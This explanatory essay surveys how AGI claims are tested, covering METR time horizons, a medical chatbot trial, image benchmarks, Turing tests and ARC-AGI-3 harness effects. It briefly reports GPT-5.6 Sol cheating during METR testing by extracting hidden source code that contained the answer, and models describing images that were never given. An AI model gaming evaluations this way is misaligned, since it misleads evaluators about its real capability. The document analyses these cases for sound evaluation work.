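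The success rate a user needs depends on how long the model's work takes to check. If a task takes a person *T* hours and checking the model's attempt takes *C* hours, trying the model first saves time on average whenever its success rate is above *C ÷ T*. For an eight-hour programming task that someone can check in one hour, a 50% success rate reduces the expected time to five hours (one hour of checking, plus eight hours of work in half the cases). For advice that takes nearly as long to check as to write, even an 80% success rate may save no time. A claim of AGI requires more than saving time, because a system that a person must check every time is not working autonomously. The fair standard is how often competent people succeed at the same tasks, which can be well below 99% on hard tasks.

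### How far to trust the horizon figures

The scale is least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% range ran from under three hours to over twelve. METR later warned that the suite's figures were unreliable above 16 hours, which is well short of a week.

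*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. However, it is harder to time people on longer tasks. Timing three people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled labour, about three years of one person's work.

Horizon estimates also depend on the method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of that analysis. So the trend deserves more confidence than any one model's horizon, which is a problem for using a horizon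 as a pass mark.

Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs. Testers should decide how to score these runs before the trial. Counting them as failures seems right, since an employer would not pay for a stolen answer.

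The largest doubt is whether performance on tidy tasks predicts performance on untidy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability. Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores, which is not a METR measurement, put the best models at 26.7 hours on METR's scale on September 1, 2026. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google, for tasks that their own staff gave to models, were about 12 and 9 minutes, which is 133 and 177 times lower. The internal figures may be too low, because staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. But the uncertainty in both estimates can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold on its own, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

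METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, though. METR now calls Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

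### A medical trial with real users

In all these tests the model receives the whole problem in writing, but at work much of the necessary information is known only to other people. A randomized trial led from the University of Oxford measured the effect of this difference in medicine, where models had excellent exam results.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home.

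| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The models could give the right answers, but participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, they did not always pick it out from the others. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, but these conversations did not predict the failures of real people. Testers who use simulated users to save money may therefore miss such failures.

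A good doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them, so drawing out the facts is part of the job the model was supposed to help with, and the participants are not solely to blame. To divide the blame properly, the trial would have needed another group who consulted doctors through the same chat window. If those participants had also done badly, the fault would lie mostly with typed conversation. All three models have since been replaced, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score on medical questions would not show that they do.

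### Where a sample of work differs from a job

Much of what a worker knows is never written in a brief. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an established employee would already know the code. Leaving out this context makes the tasks slower for people, which lengthens the measured horizon, and means the model does not have to discover the context itself. Ng's training period is better because the candidate has to learn the workplace before starting work.

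Graders' taste also matters more when there is no answer key. Fable 5.1 failed Epoch's graphic design task by cramming too much into a chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. Many readers would agree with Epoch, but another firm might have wanted the extra detail. Using several graders from different employers would show how much a failure depends on one employer's preferences, but it would add to the cost of a method that already needs skilled people to write, do and mark the tasks.

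The choice of occupations can decide the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing the best models but wrong for judging generality, because an AGI test should find gaps such as being able to design chips but not run a letting agency.

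Finally, jobs change. Once Epoch's staff let a model make their basic charts, chart-making stopped being a useful test of whether a model could replace them. If every employer does this, machines will keep scoring low on a test drawn from current human work, however much of that work they take over, because the tasks they master are removed from the test. A list fixed in 2005, when Nilsson wrote, would credit machines with work that hardly anyone still pays a person to do. A tester can report one score for the jobs of a fixed year and another for today's jobs, and say which score the claim of AGI refers to.

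## Tests that require one model to handle text, images and sound

Most jobs involve several kinds of input. A builder might look at a photograph of a crack while the owner explains on the phone that it appeared after last week's storm, which changes what the builder looks for. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. Some tests for AGI, and some forecasting questions about when it will arrive, require a single model of this kind.

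Requiring a single model rules out combining specialized programs, an approach Nils Nilsson argued against. For example, a translation program, a chess program and an X-ray reader that share one chat window would not qualify.

The requirement also tests whether information from one source changes how the model interprets another. One common bundle uses a program to write a caption for a picture and a language model to answer questions about the caption. The captioning program doesn't have the question, so it may describe the house and leave out the crack the question is about. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on an exam with pictures. Captions raised the score of FLAN-T5, a text-only model, from 31.2% to 31.9%, while GPT-4V, which received the pictures directly, scored 55.7%. GPT-4V was also the stronger language model, but that explains little of the gap, because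 GPT-4 without pictures scored only 33.8%. Captioning has improved since 2023, so a bundle built today might do better.

### Checking that a system is unified

A tester can first check which inputs a model accepts. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists text and images as inputs for OpenAI's Astra model and text as its only output. Astra would need a second program to transcribe the recording in a test that includes sound.

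Because a transcript loses the tone of voice, a tester can check for this kind of bundle from the outside. Suppose a woman in a recording says "Lovely, just what I needed" in either a warm or a flat voice, and a photograph shows either a birthday present or a punctured tyre. The tester presents all four combinations and asks how she feels. If the answers change with the photograph but never with the voice, the system probably reads a transcript. People should answer the same four versions, to confirm that the voice changes their answers.

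Tool use makes it harder to tell a single system from a bundle of systems. A model that enlarges part of an image before answering still seems like one system, since it has to decide where to look, as a person with a magnifying glass does. It contributes much less if it sends the whole image to a specialist program and repeats the reply. The tester can ask for a log of every program the model called, run the test with and without tools, and publish both scores. The tester should also not let the developer choose different components for different tasks, because a general system should make that choice itself.

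However, a complete ban on bundles of models may be too strict. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-imaging system that combines several models and checks whether each model's answer depends on the image. The individual models sometimes described images that nobody had given them, but the combined system never did. If the definition of AGI concerns only what a system can do, a bundle that handles unfamiliar tasks should count.

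### An exam with pictures

MMMU, the exam on which Yue and colleagues tried captions, is the best-known test of text and images together. It has about 11,500 questions in 30 college subjects, from music to electronics, with images such as charts, paintings, X-rays and chemical structures. Fifty college students collected the questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks. They left out law and linguistics because those subjects had too few questions with useful pictures. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options.

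For the human baseline, 90 college seniors each answered 30 questions in their own subject. They could use textbooks but not the internet, and scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. GPT-4V scored 55.7% in 2023. Yue and colleagues designed the exam with "Expert AGI" in mind, meaning a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across many tasks. They regard a strong score as necessary for that level but not sufficient, partly because nobody knows what score the top tenth would get. The definition calls for a stronger comparison group than college seniors.

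A year later, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the exam harder to pass by guessing. It removed questions that text-only models could answer, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version in which the question appears inside a screenshot or photograph. GPT-4o's score fell from 69.1% on the original exam to 54.0% with up to ten options and 49.7% when the question was part of the image.

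People were not tested again, so the human range of 73.0–85.4% is an estimate. It is based on the seniors' old answers, with some replaced by random picks from the longer list of options, and it assumes that people would do equally well on screenshots. Both the replacement method and the assumption about screenshots are plausible, but a tester who wants to use the top of that range as a pass mark should measure human performance directly.

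By 2026 MMMU-Pro was saturated. In Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which uses the four-option version, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on September 1 with 90.6%, slightly above the best human score. The top twelve models were within three points, and each score has a standard deviation of about one point. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* gives 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

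### Questions that a model can answer without the picture

In one of the original MMMU questions, the test-taker sees a cartoon and must choose which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". The options are western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. A text-only model correctly picked the farmers, using the fact that the Grange was a farmers' organization. A historian could also answer without seeing the cartoon, so the correct answer provides no evidence that the model can interpret one.

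Researchers can check whether a test requires a model to use its images by running it again without them. Asadi and colleagues did this in early 2026 with the 1,730 four-option questions of MMMU-Pro. The test's designers had already removed questions that the text-only models of 2024 could answer, but three newer models still got between 45% and 50% right without images, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

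How much this says about vision depends on all three numbers. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without, and guessing gives 25%. If the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions from the text alone and guesses the rest, then:

score without images = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

A score of 60% without images gives *k* = 47%, so only about 53% of the questions test vision at all. The share of those that the model answers by using the image is:

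share read from the image = (score with images − score without) ÷ (1 − score without)

With images, the first model gains 20 of a possible 40 points, or 50%. A second model that also scores 80% with images but only 25% without them gains 55 of a possible 75 points, or 73%, and every question tests its vision. The second model is considerably better at using images, even though both have the same headline score. The 20-point gain alone would wrongly suggest that the first model hardly uses images.

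Applied to the three models on MMMU-Pro, the formula gives:

| Model | With images | Without images | Estimated share read from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 37% |

The formula assumes that adding the image never makes a model miss a question it would answer correctly without it. That may be false for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the model's score with images may be too low, since Vals AI measured 81.3% for an experimental version on the same kind of questions.

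When testers remove images as a control, they often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, which can understate how well it scores without images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question with that instruction than when they removed the image without comment. Without the instruction, models tend to describe an imaginary picture and reason from it. In a separate set of questions, Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that did not exist, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Testers should therefore remove images without comment to measure the score, and separately count how often the model points out that there is no image.

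*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a fuller version of the control, running each question under four conditions: image and text, text only, image only, and answer options only. A high score with only the answer options would mean that the wrong options are too easy to spot.

Removing the questions that can be answered without images is harder than showing that they exist. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 428 of the 1,730. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³), so many of the deleted questions may have been good. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows the same problem with five models. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly without the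 image, while guessing alone would produce 70%. On open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the figure was 17.5%.

Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models eight attempts at each of 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks, without the images. The researchers removed 40.7% of the questions because the models' average accuracy was too high. The models averaged 51.2% on the original MMMU without images. Further filters for questions that were too easy or faulty left only 15.7% of MMMU.

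The ranking of 27 models hardly changed after this cleaning, but their average score fell by 20.3%. Questions that don't need the picture therefore have little effect on comparisons between models. They are a serious problem for an AGI test with a fixed pass mark, because they can help a model pass even if its vision hasn't improved.

Newer benchmarks vary in how well they prevent models from answering questions without the image. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. The benchmark with the clearest gap between the two conditions uses open-ended questions about everyday scenes, and people still do much better on it than models.

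### Clocks, parked cars and children's puzzles

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that any attentive adult should be able to answer from a picture or a short video, such as whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars or why a man stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%, and only 6.6% without the pictures and videos. Claude Fable 5.1 got 40.8%, though it leads Vals AI's ranking on college-level questions with 90.6%.

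The way questions were selected raises the human score. Reviewers threw out any question on which they disagreed, keeping 522 of 3,466, so the test consists of scenes that people interpret the same way. Models might be less than 40 points behind humans on scenes chosen at random. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0% on the same test, and Anthropic's Opus models rose from 23.5% (version 4.8) to 44.6% (version 5.5).

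Reading an analogue clock is even simpler. When the test ClockBench came out in 2025, people's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave the correct time. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the hands showed. GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of photographs of real clocks. Watch advertisements usually show that time, so the models had probably seen it far more often than any other.

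Citing Stanford's AI Index, Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* that the best ClockBench score by April 2026 was GPT-5.4's 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people. Several generations of models have come out since then.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports similar improvement on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, and on MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space. Khoja helped write a definition of AGI in which visual processing is one of ten abilities.

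| Test | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | about 90% | 11.1% (GPT-5 High) | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High) |
| SPACE (part) | 88.9% | 43.8% (GPT-4o) | 70.8% (GPT-5) |
| MindCube | higher than both models | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% | 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 11.1% comes from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, where the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, three times as much as the version that reasons at length. Qwen 3-VL, a Chinese model, also did better without extended reasoning, scoring 39.4% without it and 14.4% with it. The models probably misread the position of the hands and then reasoned from the wrong position, since more reasoning should help if the difficulty lay in working out the time from the hands.

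Other evidence suggests that models struggle mainly with seeing. Khoja and Hiscott note that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to wrong inferences about what was not visible, and only 5% to faulty logic.

*BabyVision* (2026) collects 388 puzzles of 22 types that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language, such as spotting a difference or following a path. It reports that models were consistently weak at them. In a companion test, the model draws its answer, because a path is easier to trace than to describe. These puzzles complement MMMU because they require almost no knowledge, so a model can't make up for poor vision with what it has learned from text.

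### Watching a film

The bet Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022 included a film test as well as the test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to watch a film and say accurately what was going on, including who the characters were and what motivated them. A film combines moving pictures, speech and music, and the viewer has to remember earlier scenes to understand later ones.

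The images-removed control matters even more for questions about a film. A language model's training data probably includes reviews and plot summaries of every well-known film, so the tester needs an unreleased one. The system should also answer the same questions from the subtitles, the soundtrack and the pictures separately. The best questions require at least two of these, such as why a character is packing a suitcase while saying that everything is fine. People who have watched the film once would provide the baseline.

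The way the harness supplies a film to a model can determine the result. Some models take video files directly, while others receive a series of still frames. Guo and colleagues gave models that needed still frames at most 500, which would be about one every 14 seconds in a two-hour film. With 50 frames, the limit that Asadi and colleagues used for videos, the gap would be almost two and a half minutes. A glance between two characters would probably fall between frames, and a wrong answer about it would then be due to the sampling, not the model's understanding. Even with short clips, 23 of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on video than on still images.

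### Turing's conversation game

In conversation, a judge can follow up on a weak answer, which the fixed questions of a film test don't allow. In the usual version of Alan Turing's game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing suggested conversations of five minutes.

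Early results with language models came from a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to only one partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and correctly identified real people as human 67% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the version with two partners in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their 284 participants, students and paid online workers, played 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages. The study also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention.

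| Machine | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

GPT-4.5 played a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. Judges picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a forecasting market on a stricter Turing test, argues that no judge should do worse than chance, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have made these judges right 73% of the time, so they could detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misinterpreted it.

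Whether GPT-4.5 needed the character to pass depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about the end of the century, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Judges were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions, which meets Turing's prediction but not the stricter standard that judges do no better than chance.

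### Two hours with experts

Five minutes of small talk gives judges little time to find a machine's weaknesses. Matthew Barnett wrote a harder version of the Turing test for the forecasting site Metaculus. The judges and human participants must all understand how current AI systems work and fail, and they all try to make the machine lose. A related forecasting question also lets participants exchange images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app.

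| | Jones and Bergen's 2025 test | Two-hour adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 5 minutes | At least 2 hours |
| Judges | Students and online workers | People with expert knowledge of AI |
| Medium | Text | Text, with images and audio in one version |
| Standard for a pass | Judges choose the machine at least about half the time | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the human participants |

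Barnett's pass rule is more lenient than it sounds. A fifth of the five human participants is one person, so the machine passes if at least half of the judges find it more convincing than at least one human. It fails only if more than half rank it last. The test's difficulty comes from its length and the expertise involved.

The rule doesn't fix the number of judges, though that number affects the result. Suppose each judge has a 40% chance of rating the machine above at least one person, so the machine should fail. It would still pass about 35% of the time with three judges, 18% with 30, and 3% with 100.

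Images would make the test much harder for current models. Suppose a judge sends ten questions like those of Guo and colleagues and accepts as human anyone who gets at least eight right. At the success rates in their study, a person would pass about 97% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 8%, assuming the questions are independent and Astra has no extra tools. A judge with two hours would easily have time for ten photographs.

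A machine that has to send voice messages can fail a test because its breathing sounds wrong, which has little to do with intelligence. Turing used typed messages to exclude such differences. A tester could let judges send recordings but require typed replies, which would test listening without testing voice imitation.

### Whether deceiving judges measures ability

Supporters of the Turing test can argue that it is flexible because the judge can ask about anything, as in Andrew Ng's work test. The version with two partners is also demanding, because the machine has to seem more human than a person who is trying to win. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't achieve this. Turing argued that judges who cannot tell a person from a machine have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

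The judges' behavior weakens this case. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a machine does better by hiding what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is rather than measuring intelligence directly.

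The most telling result is that giving GPT-4.5 a character doubled its score, from 36% to 73%, without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters that people wrote the instructions, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default, and adapting to a role is itself a useful ability. That is a good answer to the question of who deserves credit for the pass, but a measure of general intelligence should not double because a model adopts a character and uses slang.

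Some commenters on the Manifold market expect that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as a two-hour test requires. A system that can do everything a person can do could therefore still fail by admitting that it is a machine. Others reply that the test is deliberately biased against the machine, because a system that passes anyway would leave little doubt.

Both sides can be right if passing is stronger evidence about ability than failing. Deceiving experts for two hours, with photographs and recordings, would take broad knowledge, good perception and a detailed understanding of people, so few systems without general ability would manage it. A system could fail because it answers honestly, knows too much or writes oddly, so a failure is weak evidence about its ability. Passing the five-minute version is not strong evidence either, because even a chatbot from the 1960s fooled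 almost a quarter of the judges.

A tester who wants the Turing test's flexibility without its deception can keep the judge but not require the machine to pose as a person, as Ng's test does. The Turing test is still the right choice for finding out whether a machine can pass as a person, for instance to assess the risk of fraud.

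## Unfamiliar games, and how the test software changes the score

The Turing test leaves judges to decide what counts as intelligence. Chollet argued in 2019 that this makes it useless for tracking progress, because the judges have no clear definition of it. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new instead.

His proposal distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Two older definitions of AI differ in the same way. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had in mind tasks that machines "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A developer can therefore meet Minsky's definition, but not McCarthy's,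 by preparing a system for the task.

The distinction also suggests a way to avoid contamination. A tester can invent tasks that nobody has prepared for and measure how much experience a model needs to master each one, instead of looking for signs that the model has seen the questions.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's first test of this kind is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas about objects and shapes, not language or schooling.

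Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public tasks, but the scores came from a separate set.

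ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers kept the format but tried to exclude tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. People needed about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on the previous version. The claim that people can solve every task is weaker than it sounds because, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out, a participant counted as solving a task after solving any one of its parts, and about a third of the tasks have more than one part.

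The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner reached 91.25%.

By then ARC Prize had stopped trusting the format. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would leave little in the hidden test that was new, even if no question exactly matched a training puzzle. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or its colour code. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's code does.

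### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small original video games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

The model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to press keys to find out what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The first level is easy enough to complete by accident, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

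The designers tried to make recall useless. They left out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. A model's training data may include walkthroughs of an old Atari game such as Montezuma's Revenge, but none exist for a private game. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The rest form two private sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for contests. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

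To set a human baseline, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game, with a limit of 30 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter with it.

### Counting moves

The score for each level depends on how many moves the AI system takes:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

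Here *a* is the number of moves the system made, and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. Reasoning and tool use don't count as moves.

Suppose the median person completes a level in 10 moves. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 12 scores 69%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human median, so a system that needs 50 moves scores 4% and one that needs more scores zero.

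Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches the human median on the first four but never completes the fifth scores 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The final score is the average across all games.

This baseline is higher than a typical participant's performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. If only four of the ten players complete a level, ARC Prize uses the third-best of them as the median, and the other seven did worse or never finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's launch slogan, "Humans score 100%", doesn't describe the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Squaring explains part of this, since someone who completes every level but takes one and a half times the median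 number of moves scores only 44%.

The baseline was originally even stricter. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two corrections after launch. The first changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, so that one lucky run would not set it. If the second-best player took 12 moves and the median player took 18, a system that took 18 would have scored 44% under the old rule and would score 100% now.

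The second correction raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that a system can make up for a weak level with strong ones. If a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes 20% more moves than the median person on the fifth, it scores 99.8% for the game. Under the old cap it would have scored 90%. A score near 100% therefore doesn't mean that a system matched the baseline on every level.

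Both changes made high scores easier to get. But ARC Prize had made them by April, when the best models still scored below 1%, so it did not design them to suit a particular winner.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set the record of 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for OpenAI's new model, from the same 55 private games but with different harnesses.

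With the standard harness, Astra could write notes to itself and carry them forward, but its hidden reasoning disappeared between moves. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, kept that reasoning and summarized long conversations so that Astra could go on using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
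|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness affected the score more than the effort setting did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, but it is only 1.6 points above their average of 98.3%.

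At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes, which give some idea of how it did this, used a compact shorthand it invented for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

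Astra cost far more than the human players, though. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a player's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents per game if priced as electricity.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn "as efficiently as a human can". Whether Astra does so therefore depends on what one counts, because it needs fewer moves than a person but much more money. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the choice to count only moves "opinionated", and defends it because moves can be compared directly between people and machines. Counting moves measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, but leaves out everything it learned in training, which Chollet originally argued a fair comparison should take into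 account.

### Common conditions or the whole system

ARC Prize at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores, because those scores could reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers as well as the model's. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that suited some games, but it did not make the model better at learning the rest.

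OpenAI objected in July that the official setup was not neutral either. The setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, cut off the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

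Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but accepts it as long as testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

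Common conditions are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface and no company gains from better supporting software. They also test whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, a standard that Astra's score of 62.7% does not meet.

Testing the deployed system shows what a customer would get. It also seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that lets a model write and run its own programs is a different case, because the human players had no such tools. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but that score measures the whole system and is much weaker evidence about the model.

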